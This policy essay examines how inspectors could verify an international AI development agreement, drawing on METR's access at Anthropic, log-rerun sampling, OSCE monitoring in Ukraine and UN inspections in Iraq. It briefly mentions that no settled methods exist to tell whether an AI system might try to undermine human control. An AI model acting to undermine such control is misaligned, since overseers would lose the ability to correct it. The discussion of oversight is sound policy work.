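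Choussat and Khoja say that none of this needs new technology. According to them, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so inspectors would only need read-only access. Part of this claim is well supported. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and they expect these to offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. The other three rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them, and a determined state could probably get around those until researchers make substantial progress.

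The weak point is that the records may not be genuine. Choussat and Khoja mention the sceptics' worry that a hostile government could fake workloads to deceive chip monitors. Such a government could also put false entries into the logs, because the inspectors would depend on systems the companies already operate. It would have to make the logs agree with the electricity meter, the screens and the accounts of hundreds of employees, which is difficult but perhaps possible for a state. Baker and colleagues similarly say that nobody knows how well interviews and whistleblowing work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

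The amount of reading is another difficulty. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each write 50 messages a day, and an inspector can read 500 messages an hour. Reading everything would take 200 hours a day, or 25 inspectors reading full time. Choussat and Khoja suggest using AI agents to search for suspicious material, either the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The technology exists, but using a suspected company's own agents to search its records is questionable.

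Inspectors with full access could establish that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could not certify that the resulting model was safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads by hand. Votkinsk is a less convenient comparison, because the inspectors there stayed outside the plant and depended on a machine that took 21 months to bring into use. Whole-Lab Inspection needs little new equipment mainly because it doesn't protect secrets from the inspectors. New technology would let inspectors check a claim without learning how the other country builds its AI.

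Choussat and Khoja accept that loss, arguing that AI companies leak so much through staff turnover, bribery and hacking that inspectors would not make much difference. They also intend inspection to be mutual. That defence is weaker for enhanced inspection, because after a breach only one country would have to open its laboratories. Its government would probably see a large difference between the risk of leaks and giving its rival daily access to its secrets.

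### METR's evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators something like resident access. On October 15, 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

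Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms improve on the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the company's risk reporting, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but did not, and redacted nothing.

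Deeper access let METR disagree with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind such conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

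This division between seeing and publishing may be the most useful part of the arrangement for a treaty. A technical secretariat could likewise see everything and report only its conclusion and a description of what it had to leave out. But the other government would have to trust the secretariat more than it trusts the host.

METR's arrangement is otherwise much easier than treaty inspection. Anthropic volunteered for it and chose the evaluator, and nobody has accused the company of breaking an international agreement. A rival power's inspectors would also want to see the design of the models.

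OpenAI's arrangements with four outside assessors, signed in November 2026, are narrower still. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes them as short pilots with limits on whom the assessors may talk to. One assessor, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Inspectors under a treaty would need a stronger rule, because an accused state has strong reasons not to confirm what its employees have said.

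### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors can test whether logs are genuine by rerunning a sample of the logged jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator records enough about each job for someone else to repeat it. If the results match, the chips probably did the work recorded in the log.

The sample can be small. A centre with 20,000 H100s in servers of eight would produce 1.8 million log entries a month if it logged one entry per server per hour. If the operator falsified 5% of them to hide a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time. A trusted centre with 100 H100s could rerun those 60 in under five hours. If the operator falsified only 0.5%, inspectors would need about 600 entries for the same chance, and rerunning them at the same centre would take two days. These figures assume that inspectors can rerun each entry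 separately and always recognise a false one.

Building a centre that both sides trust is the hard part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this a tall order, and warns that the code and models involved could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved research problems, such as recognising programs and data designed to pass the test while hiding other work. For now, inspectors could watch the host rerun a job on the host's own machines. That would catch a careless forger but leave the host in control of the test.

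Some checks and restrictions don't require looking at code. Inspectors could require the operator to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together efficiently. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, plus cameras and visits to make sure nobody adds another cable, and it is much less drastic than powering the chips off. However, lawful work with images or video might need faster connections between groups.

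Inspectors could also check the code once, record how much power the approved work draws, and afterwards monitor only the power. Without the initial check, an operator could easily defeat this by slowing a training run perhaps 20% to make it resemble ordinary use.

### What access exposes

A visit to an undeclared site may be the only way to find hidden chips, but it can also do the most damage to an innocent host. If the building turns out to be a military laboratory, the inspectors will have learnt where it is, who works there and how well the host guards it.

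Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this problem explains why arms control so often fails. Monitoring has to show enough to reassure one state without showing so much that it endangers the other. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal that relies on satellites and spies alone can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

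λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, G is how much more the cheating state would gain by succeeding than by being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the most the cheating state could lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

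With made-up values of S = 30, G = 100, λ = 0.1 and k = 1, the temptation is 9 and the expected loss is 3 + 27τ, where τ is the share of unfinished attempts that the other state would detect. The deal therefore holds only if τ is at least 22%. If satellites and spies detect 10%, the deal fails. It would hold if inspectors raised the figure to 40%, provided they learnt nothing except whether the host was arming.

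In practice, inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying. If what they learn would make an attack much easier, their government might do better by breaking the agreement and attacking. The host can foresee this and keep the inspectors out, even if it has no violation to hide, as Coe and Vaynman argue happened in Iraq. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to monitor Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

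An AI agreement would fall on both sides of that line. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what it is computing. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. The overlap is extreme for AI chips. One data centre may serve both hospitals and a defence ministry, so inspectors checking for a forbidden training run could come across the work of either.

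After a breach, the other parties need more access, but the host has more reason to fear what they will do with it. An inspector can learn how to disable a data centre by seeing where its cooling pumps are. Under the MIRI draft, the inspector's government may also claim a right to attack the data centre.

Managed access, the usual compromise, lets inspectors check a particular claim while the host shields unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a host to cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. Similarly, the Americans at Votkinsk could establish that a canister held no SS-20 without seeing how the factory built an SS-25.

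Limiting what inspectors see should work well for chip counts. The host can turn off the screens, cover the cabling and lead the inspectors along a fixed route, as long as the inspectors choose which racks to open. A trusted data centre could similarly limit what inspectors learn about training runs by reporting only whether a rerun matched the log.

Letting the host shield sensitive items works less well when the evidence is on the computers. During a chemical inspection, a host may log off its computers to protect secrets unrelated to the chemicals, but at a data centre this could hide the forbidden run. Covering equipment also can't hide the existence of a secret building or what an inspector has learned in conversation. The best a clause can do is let the host shield something only if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' question within a fixed time, and treat failure to do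 so as obstruction. Using inspectors from third countries would also help, though much less if the secretariat passed their full reports to the rival, as the MIRI draft requires.

### Matching the measure to the breach

Adding measures in a fixed order, from more visits to inspections of undeclared sites, can use up inspectors' time and goodwill on measures that cannot detect the breach. For example, ten more counts at a declared data centre cannot find chips in a warehouse across town. With a fixed order, though, everyone would know what comes next, and the parties would not have to argue about what kind of breach had occurred.

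The first measure should depend on what the inspectors need to find out. If chips are missing, inspectors should count a sample of chips, check repair records and perhaps station a team at the gate. If a training run exceeded its limit, they should read the logs and restrict the connections between machines. If a company deceived its own government, interviews with staff are likely to be more useful than any of these measures.

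Obstruction is the difficult case because inspectors do not know what the host was hiding. Resident inspectors are the best response to it, since they are already at the site and do not need a new decision for each visit.

A country that breaks one rule may be breaking others, which is the best argument against matching the extra inspection too closely to the breach. A modest general increase, such as doubling the random samples at all the country's declared sites, would cover some of that risk without opening every laboratory. If the inspection also has to be burdensome enough to deter the next breach, drafters should extend measures relevant to the breach before adding unrelated ones.

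### How many inspectors it takes

Staffing a post around the clock takes several people. Suppose each data centre has four such posts: the vehicle gate, the staff entrance, the network monitors and a patrol. If inspectors work four 12-hour shifts a week, each post needs 168 / 48 = 3.5 people, and four posts need 14. Another eight people, including a team leader, interpreters, technicians, a medic and someone to read the records, bring the number living near the site to 22. If they spend half the year at home on leave, in training or writing reports, the secretariat has to employ 44. Assume each costs $300,000 a year, including travel and housing.

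| Sites | People present | People employed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | $13 million |
| 5 | 110 | 220 | $66 million |
| 20 | 440 | 880 | $264 million |

The figure of 22 is plausible, given that the INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at each plant. Cameras could replace some of the guards but few of the specialists, so halving the number of posts would cut the total staff per site only from 44 to 30. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $40,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $800 million, so a year of resident inspection would add less than 2% to the price of the chips.

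On these assumptions, staffing a single post takes seven employees, one more than METR has at Anthropic. METR's team assesses risks rather than guarding gates, but it may still be small for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

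The host country also needs staff to escort the inspectors. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials escorted the American inspectors whenever the Americans left their compound, and each outing had to be requested 24 hours in advance. A country that has to find escorts with security clearances for five sites at short notice may cause delays without intending to.

Finding suitable inspectors could take far longer than raising the money to pay them. Inspectors need to understand data centres or AI research, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies that would be inspected. Their own government or the secretariat has to investigate their backgrounds, because they will learn valuable secrets and some may later want jobs with a competitor of the company they inspected. The host will also want to investigate them, in case any are spies.

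The host therefore has to approve a list of reserve inspectors while relations are calm. It could object to individual names at that stage, but not once an alarm is open, because it might then object to everyone. The list also has to be longer than the team. If the host rejects 20% of the candidates and 15% of the rest are unavailable on the day, a team of 44 requires about 65 names. Reserve inspectors could stay in practice by joining baseline inspections, which would also teach them the layout of the sites.

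The United States did something like this in 1988, when it sent one of the 20 teams it had trained for the initial INF Treaty inspections to help at Votkinsk until the permanent staff arrived. Other teams then took over every 15 days for the first six weeks. Even so, the preparations were considerable. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes a new agency, visits to both plants and three rounds of technical talks between January and the summer.

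The first resident inspectors arrived about seven months after the treaty was signed, even though both governments wanted the scheme to work. If a secretariat started recruiting only after an alarm and moved at the same pace, 600 hidden H100s could complete ten forbidden runs before any inspectors were at the gate.

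## Adding monitors when a ceasefire is broken

A ceasefire mission in Ukraine started much faster. On March 21, 2014, the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, agreed to send civilian monitors, and the first arrived in Kyiv within 24 hours. The decision also allowed the mission to grow fivefold without another vote, which makes it a useful precedent for a clause that adds inspectors after a breach.

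Ceasefires differ from arms control in ways that limit the comparison. The monitors in Ukraine regularly recorded hundreds of violations a day, and sometimes thousands, while foreign ministers took up the matter of just three unscanned railcars at Votkinsk. Both sides in Ukraine fired, each blamed the other, and the mission had no mandate to decide who was responsible. The work was also dangerous. Armed groups abducted eight monitors in May 2014 and held them for about a month, and in April 2017 an explosion killed a paramedic, Joseph Stone, in one of the mission's armoured vehicles.

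### How the mission in Ukraine grew

The OSCE initially sent 100 monitors and allowed up to 400 more "as necessary and according to the situation". The Chief Monitor, who headed the mission, had to notify the member states and Ukraine of the details, but nobody had to prove a violation or accuse anyone first. The mission had standing permission to grow, but no event automatically required it to.

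The quick start took years of preparation. According to the OSCE's *A Peaceful Presence*, a history of the mission's first five years, officials had drawn up a list of staff willing to deploy in a crisis, much like the list of reserve inspectors an AI agreement would need. They also kept an inventory of armoured cars, satellite phones and flak jackets that other missions could lend. Within four days, 41 people from headquarters and other missions had set off. The OSCE had already negotiated the monitors' legal immunities with Ukraine, although the Ukrainian parliament took two months to ratify them.

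| Date | What had happened | Monitors allowed | Monitors in place or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Russia had annexed Crimea, but there was no war yet in the east | 100, plus up to 400 | First arrivals within 24 hours |
| September 2014 | The first Minsk agreement gave the mission a ceasefire to monitor | Unchanged | 358 by the end of the year |
| March 2015 | The ceasefire had collapsed and the parties had signed a second agreement | 1,000 | About 470, with a target of 700 |
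| February 2017 | Heavy fighting had broken out around the town of Avdiivka | Unchanged | 800 planned |

The first two expansions followed a new task and a wider war, not a particular violation. The members had not designed the mission to monitor a ceasefire, because there was no fighting when they created it. Its broad mandate let it take on the job in September 2014 without new negotiations among 57 governments. But even with permission for 500 monitors, it had only 358 by the end of that year. Agreeing the number in advance removed the political delay, but recruiting people still took time.

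In March 2015 the OSCE (2015) doubled the ceiling on monitors and repeated the phrase "as necessary and according to the situation". The mission was already close to its original limit. RFE/RL's *OSCE Agrees To Extend Ukraine Mission, Expand Size* (2015) put the number of monitors at about 470. The members also agreed to pay €65 million in compulsory contributions for the year ahead and left the rest of the budget to voluntary donors.

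The February 2017 plan comes closest to a response to violations. Days after the fighting at Avdiivka, the OSCE's Secretary General announced that the mission would grow to 800 monitors, The Moscow Times (2017) reported. The existing ceiling allowed this. The next month, the members set the mission's annual budget at €105.5 million, according to UNIAN's *Mandate of OSCE SMM to Ukraine extended by one year* (2017). That is about €132,000 for each of 800 monitors, including support staff, vehicles and drones.

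Money was not always the main constraint. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), a policy brief drawing on nine interviews with former staff and officials, reports that the mission spent only 60% of its planned budget in 2016. Member states chose most of the monitors and lent them to the mission. This was fast, but some overqualified people drove armoured cars while the mission lacked specialists who could analyse drone images.

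Russia agreed to each of these steps, and in a statement attached to the 2015 decision it complained that the text left out its call for satellite images, drones and radar. Meanwhile, the armed groups Russia backed in eastern Ukraine were turning monitors away. A government gives up little by voting for more monitors if it or its allies can still stop them at a checkpoint.

### What the extra monitors changed

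With more people, the mission could house monitors closer to the fighting. It opened its first two forward bases in September 2015 and had ten by June 2017, although poor security kept some empty. Ertuğrul Apakan, the first Chief Monitor, thought that the constant presence of monitors had reduced shelling near some populated areas, but he ran the mission and did not compare these areas with similar ones that had no monitors. A clearer benefit is that in 2019 monitors arranged and monitored 1,441 local ceasefires so that workers could repair water, power, gas and telephone systems serving more than five million people.

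The monitors did not stop the violations, and recorded 299,633 of them in 2019. In July 2020 the two sides agreed on stronger ceasefire measures, and the daily average fell from 623 to 33, according to figures from Kyiv Post. The mission had cut its patrols because of the pandemic, but about as many as before were recording violations, so the fall was probably real. In 2021 it recorded almost 94,000 violations, UATV (2022) reported, or about 257 a day. Violations had fallen by 95% and then risen almost eightfold while the number of monitors changed little. Earlier promises to respect the ceasefire, at Easter or the start of the school year, had also brought brief calm, so both sides could evidently hold their fire when their leaders wanted them to.

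Friedrich and Mackiewicz call the extra monitors an "overcompensation" for the lack of political or military consequences when somebody broke the ceasefire. Governments could feel they were doing something, and debates about staff and equipment distracted from the lack of political will. Their criticism seems right about deterrence, but a government that wanted reliable information or a working water supply did get some benefit from the money it spent.

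Recorded violations are also an unreliable measure of success, because additional monitors notice a larger share of the violations that occur. Suppose the true number of violations falls from 1,000 a day to 800 while extra patrols raise the share that monitors notice from 30% to 50%. The recorded number then rises from 300 to 400, even though the situation has improved. The same could happen when extra inspectors at a country's data centres start finding old clerical errors.

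Some gaps in monitoring needed different tools rather than more people. Monitors generally could not patrol at night, when much of the shooting took place, so the mission installed thermal cameras and flew drones. In 2019, drones spotted about half of the weapons that monitors found in forbidden areas. The mission had lost 29 drones by March 2019, many to gunfire or jamming.

No number of monitors or drones could make up for the lack of a weapons inventory. Four years after the second Minsk agreement, the two sides still had not given the mission full details of how many heavy weapons they had and where. Monitors could report a howitzer in the wrong place, but they could not verify that the sides had withdrawn all of them. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a party had never declared its chips, because extra inspectors would have no declared total to check their count against.

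### Denied access and the end of the mission

The areas outside government control were the hardest for monitors to reach and the most important to inspect. In 2020 the mission found over 1,800 weapons in prohibited locations, 87% of them in those areas, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). Ukrainian forces also occasionally kept monitors out of installations on their side, as SCEEUS's *Achievements and Limitations of the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* notes, but far less often.

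Figures on denied access can be as misleading as figures on violations. About 10% of patrols in eastern Ukraine faced a restriction in the first half of 2020, compared with 4% in the second half. The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) warns against reading this as progress. Armed groups had started blocking monitors at the front line in March, citing the pandemic, and the mission had also cut its own travel. Monitors therefore made fewer trips to places where they were usually turned away. Of the restrictions that remained, 93% were in areas outside government control. A better measure would count the places that monitors needed to see but could not, whether or not anyone had formally refused them.

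Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that blocked access also led to too much monitoring of territory held by Ukraine, which was easier to enter. Without a rule on where additional monitors go, they may end up mostly watching the side that cooperates.

The mission never controlled the border that weapons and troops could cross. The first Minsk agreement clearly provided for monitoring the border, but the second did not, and Ukraine had no control over about 400 kilometres of it. The OSCE (2021) reported that new restrictions were effectively preventing the mission from operating.

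Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended the monitoring. The OSCE evacuated its international staff, and on March 31 Russia objected to renewing the mandate (Wittkowsky 2022, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*). Renewal required consensus, so Russia's objection closed the mission. The members had agreed in advance how many monitors the mission could add, but any one of them could end it at the next renewal.

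### Clauses in other agreements

In Syria, monitoring was cut back as violence increased. In April 2012, the United Nations Security Council authorised up to 300 unarmed military observers for 90 days, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2043*. Their deployment depended on the Secretary-General's assessment of the situation, including whether the reduction in violence was holding. The fighting escalated, and on June 16 the mission's commander suspended patrols because of it. This protected the observers, but it also let the party responsible for the violence stop the patrols by making the violence worse.

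The supplements to the Minsk agreements responded to violations with meetings. Two supplements mentioned emergency sessions of the group in which Russia, Ukraine and the OSCE negotiated. They also gave some follow-up work to a joint centre of Russian and Ukrainian officers. That centre had no clear terms of reference, its two contingents increasingly worked separately, and the Russian officers left in December 2017.

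According to the International Peace Institute's *Prioritizing and Sequencing* (2019), the 2019 peace agreement in the Central African Republic also set deadlines so unrealistic that armed groups had plausible excuses for missing them, and poor monitoring led to a weak response to violations. An AI agreement that gave a host one day to explain 600 missing chips would invite similar excuses.

None of these arrangements adds monitors automatically after a violation. The OSCE's permission to expand comes closest, but officials had to decide whether to use it. Drafters looking for a better model could search PA-X, the University of Edinburgh's database of peace agreements, though they would learn little from a clause's text about how well it worked.

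### Whether monitoring makes peace last

Ceasefires with monitors can break down more often than those without, even if monitoring helps, because monitors tend to go where peace is most doubtful. The following invented example has 100 ceasefires, half of them easy to keep and half hard.

| Type of ceasefire | Broke down with monitors | Broke down without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
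| Hard | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All | 25 of 50 (50%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Monitors reduce the risk in both groups. But someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that they make matters worse.

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tried to separate these effects by studying nearly 50 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. She estimated the risk of renewed fighting over time, allowing for conditions that affect the chances of peace from the start, such as how destructive the war was, the balance of power and whether one side had won decisively. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help.

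Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) turned to civil wars. She first examined where peacekeepers go, then adjusted for the difficulty of those cases. She again found that peace lasted longer when peacekeepers were present, and in a later book she estimated that they cut the risk of another war by more than half.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that adding monitors after a violation works. Peacekeepers often carry weapons and do much more than observe. Fortna also compares places with and without peacekeepers, rather than missions that grew after a violation with missions that stayed the same size. She could adjust only for what she could measure, so her estimates would be too favourable if diplomats sent peacekeepers to countries whose leaders had privately decided to stop fighting.

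That second kind of selection is a greater worry for research on written clauses. The Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame, tracks how far the parties carried out 34 comprehensive peace agreements from 1989 to 2012. Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty used it in *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (2017) and found that parties carried out more of an agreement if it included safeguards such as verification, dispute resolution procedures and temporary power-sharing. Verification may make parties more likely to comply, but parties that already intend to comply may also be readier to accept it. In that case, forcing the same clause on a reluctant party would achieve less.

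### Proposals for Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

People planning a new ceasefire in Ukraine have mostly focused on the consequences of violations. Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest restoring economic sanctions automatically once violations pass an agreed threshold, or backing the monitors with a strong military force. They think the number of monitors matters far less. They would also define a violation, insist on access to all the relevant territory, and put the technical details in a long annex so that Russia could not keep reopening them.

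Their automatic sanctions would apply only to Russia, which they regard as the aggressor. This avoids having to decide who fired, but the United States and China could not easily copy it, since neither would sign an AI agreement that punished only itself. If a threshold applied to both sides, someone would have to determine who committed each violation. Otherwise either side could provoke exchanges of fire until the other faced sanctions. The level of the threshold also matters. A limit of 100 violations a day would have triggered sanctions at the average rates of early 2020 and of 2021, but not at the average rate in the months between.

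The American 28-point peace plan that became public in November 2025 contained less about inspection. A "Peace Council" under Donald Trump would monitor the agreement and impose sanctions for violations. If Russia invaded again, it would face a military response, renewed sanctions and the loss of the plan's other benefits. The draft did not specify how the council would establish the facts.

In January 2026 a coalition of mostly European governments supporting Ukraine set out a more developed system in a Paris declaration. The United States would lead continuous monitoring of a ceasefire, and a special commission would examine breaches, decide who was responsible and choose remedies. The commission would link recording a violation to responding to it, which the OSCE mission never could. Its findings and remedies would depend on its membership and voting rules. None of the three proposals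 makes extra monitors the main response to a violation.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

The most useful precedent is the room for growth that the OSCE's members agreed in advance. They approved a mission of 100 monitors and allowed it to grow to 500 before they knew there would be a war. Negotiators of an AI agreement could authorise enough inspectors for baseline inspection plus, say, another 220, which on the earlier staffing figures would cover five data centres around the clock. They should agree on the money at the same time. At $66 million a year, the first six months would require a reserve of $33 million, which the secretariat could spend without asking the suspected country or waiting for donors.

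An AI agreement needs stricter wording than "as necessary and according to the situation". That phrase worked in Ukraine because all the governments were willing, at least officially, to have more monitors, and the Chief Monitor could judge where he needed them. A country accused of hiding a training run would argue that its situation made extra inspectors unnecessary. An automatic trigger would avoid that argument, and the head of the secretariat would decide only which specialists to send. The clause should also send the inspectors to the country where the anomaly occurred, and that country should not be able to end their authority by vetoing its renewal.

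Inspectors at data centres would have some advantages over the monitors in Ukraine. They would not normally come under fire, so a host would find it harder to cite safety as a reason to turn them away. A declared data centre also has a known location and owner, whereas monitors who heard an explosion often could not tell who had caused it. It would still be difficult to tell who was responsible if a site was undeclared, or if a government blamed a rogue company, much as Russia denied its part in the war and blamed the armed groups in Donetsk and Luhansk.

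The biggest difference is that a single violation matters more under an AI agreement. One large secret training run might end the agreement, whereas a ceasefire can survive thousands of shots, and a mission can watch the trend for months before asking for more people. Almost four months after the first Minsk ceasefire, 142 of the mission's 500 places were still unfilled. A forbidden run on the 600 missing chips could have finished long before then.

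## When a state refuses the inspectors

Even inspectors who arrive in time need the host state to admit them. No secretariat can force its way into a country, so access depends on what the host expects to gain by admitting inspectors and to lose by refusing. Other governments tried to change those expectations in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, and have been trying in Iran since the nuclear deal of 2015. Both countries admitted inspectors for years, and in both, war ended inspections that were still producing results.

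### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war. In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA would inspect the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the rest. Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

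Iraq began obstructing the inspectors almost at once. In June, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. In August the Council responded with Resolution 707, which demanded that Iraq make a full declaration, give inspectors immediate access to any site and let them fly their own aircraft. The next month, Iraqi officials trapped 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents on the nuclear weapons programme. In October the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715, which Iraq took two years to accept.

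These resolutions are an early example of enhanced inspection. The embargo was already nearly total, so the Council responded to obstruction mainly by giving the inspectors more rights.

The inspectors achieved a lot in Iraq. By 1998 UNSCOM had sent about 250 missions, some of which visited many sites. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles. The IAEA exposed the nuclear weapons programme and had removed the last weapons-usable uranium by early 1994. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until July 1995. By then UNSCOM had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could have used. The next month, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. He had run the weapons programmes, and Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents after he left.

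Iraq had also destroyed many weapons secretly in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few records. It spent the next 12 years unable to prove that they were gone. A host that panicked and scrapped its undeclared chips would have the same problem.

Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate only as long as it believed cooperation would end them. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. On October 31, 1998, Bill Clinton signed a law that made supporting Saddam's removal American policy. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM the same day. Iraq had already restricted inspections in August, so the law did not cause the break, but by then its government had little reason to expect a reward for disarming. The embargo had also caused civilians severe hardship, and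 France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to ease it.

Force worked when Iraq could stop it by backing down. In January 1993 Iraq banned UNSCOM's flights, American cruise missiles hit a factory near Baghdad, and Iraq lifted the ban within days. In November 1998 Iraq again promised to cooperate while American bombers were already in the air. A month later UNSCOM reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. The inspectors left just before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. The strikes ended without an agreement on inspectors, and Iraq admitted no UN weapons inspectors under the disarmament resolutions for almost four years.

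### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq had long complained that UNSCOM was full of spies, and it was partly right. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons and documents.

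Inspection was hard to separate from spying. The units that hid documents from the inspectors also guarded Saddam, so an intercepted call about a lorry full of files could help someone plan an attack on him. Several of the targets bombed in December 1998 belonged to those units. The complaint about spying was also convenient for Iraq, which had lied about its weapons.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and often kept paying them, whereas UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC still accepted intelligence from governments but was not supposed to give any back. Iraq nevertheless refused to admit UNMOVIC until late 2002. An AI agreement should copy UNMOVIC's rule on intelligence rather than the MIRI draft's unfiltered sharing.

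### Resolution 1441 and the war

Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, four days after George W. Bush told the United Nations that action would be unavoidable if Iraq did not comply. The UN Security Council (2002) then unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which deplored Iraq's repeated obstruction and gave it a "final opportunity" to disarm. According to a UN press release, the resolution required inspections to resume within 45 days, committed the Council to meet immediately if inspectors reported interference, and repeated the Council's warning of "serious consequences".

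The inspectors gained much wider powers. Under a 1998 compromise, they had needed diplomatic escorts to enter eight of Saddam's palace compounds. The resolution let them enter these like any other site and demand the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes (University of Texas, *The Politics of Oil*). False statements, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach (CBS News, *Text Of U.N. Iraq Resolution*). But the Council's members disagreed about which violations would justify military action, and left that question open.

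The first inspectors arrived in Iraq on November 27, and by late February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections, according to the Acronym Institute. None was announced in advance. The United Nations (2003) reported that inspectors got prompt access in virtually all cases, including to private houses and presidential sites, and that there was no convincing evidence that Iraq had known where they were going.

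Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final totals.

| | Inspections | Sites | Sites nobody had inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC (chemical, biological, missiles) | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA (nuclear) | 237 | 148 | 27 |

The two bodies together averaged almost nine inspections a day, but they had more trouble getting access to people than to buildings. They asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists and got 14, presumably because the others were afraid or had orders to refuse. Anyone drafting a clause that relies on interviews with AI researchers should expect similar refusals, at least in an authoritarian country.

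The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the range limit. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision by the time the inspectors left. Hans Blix, by then head of UNMOVIC, reported no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes. He also warned that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items still existed (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

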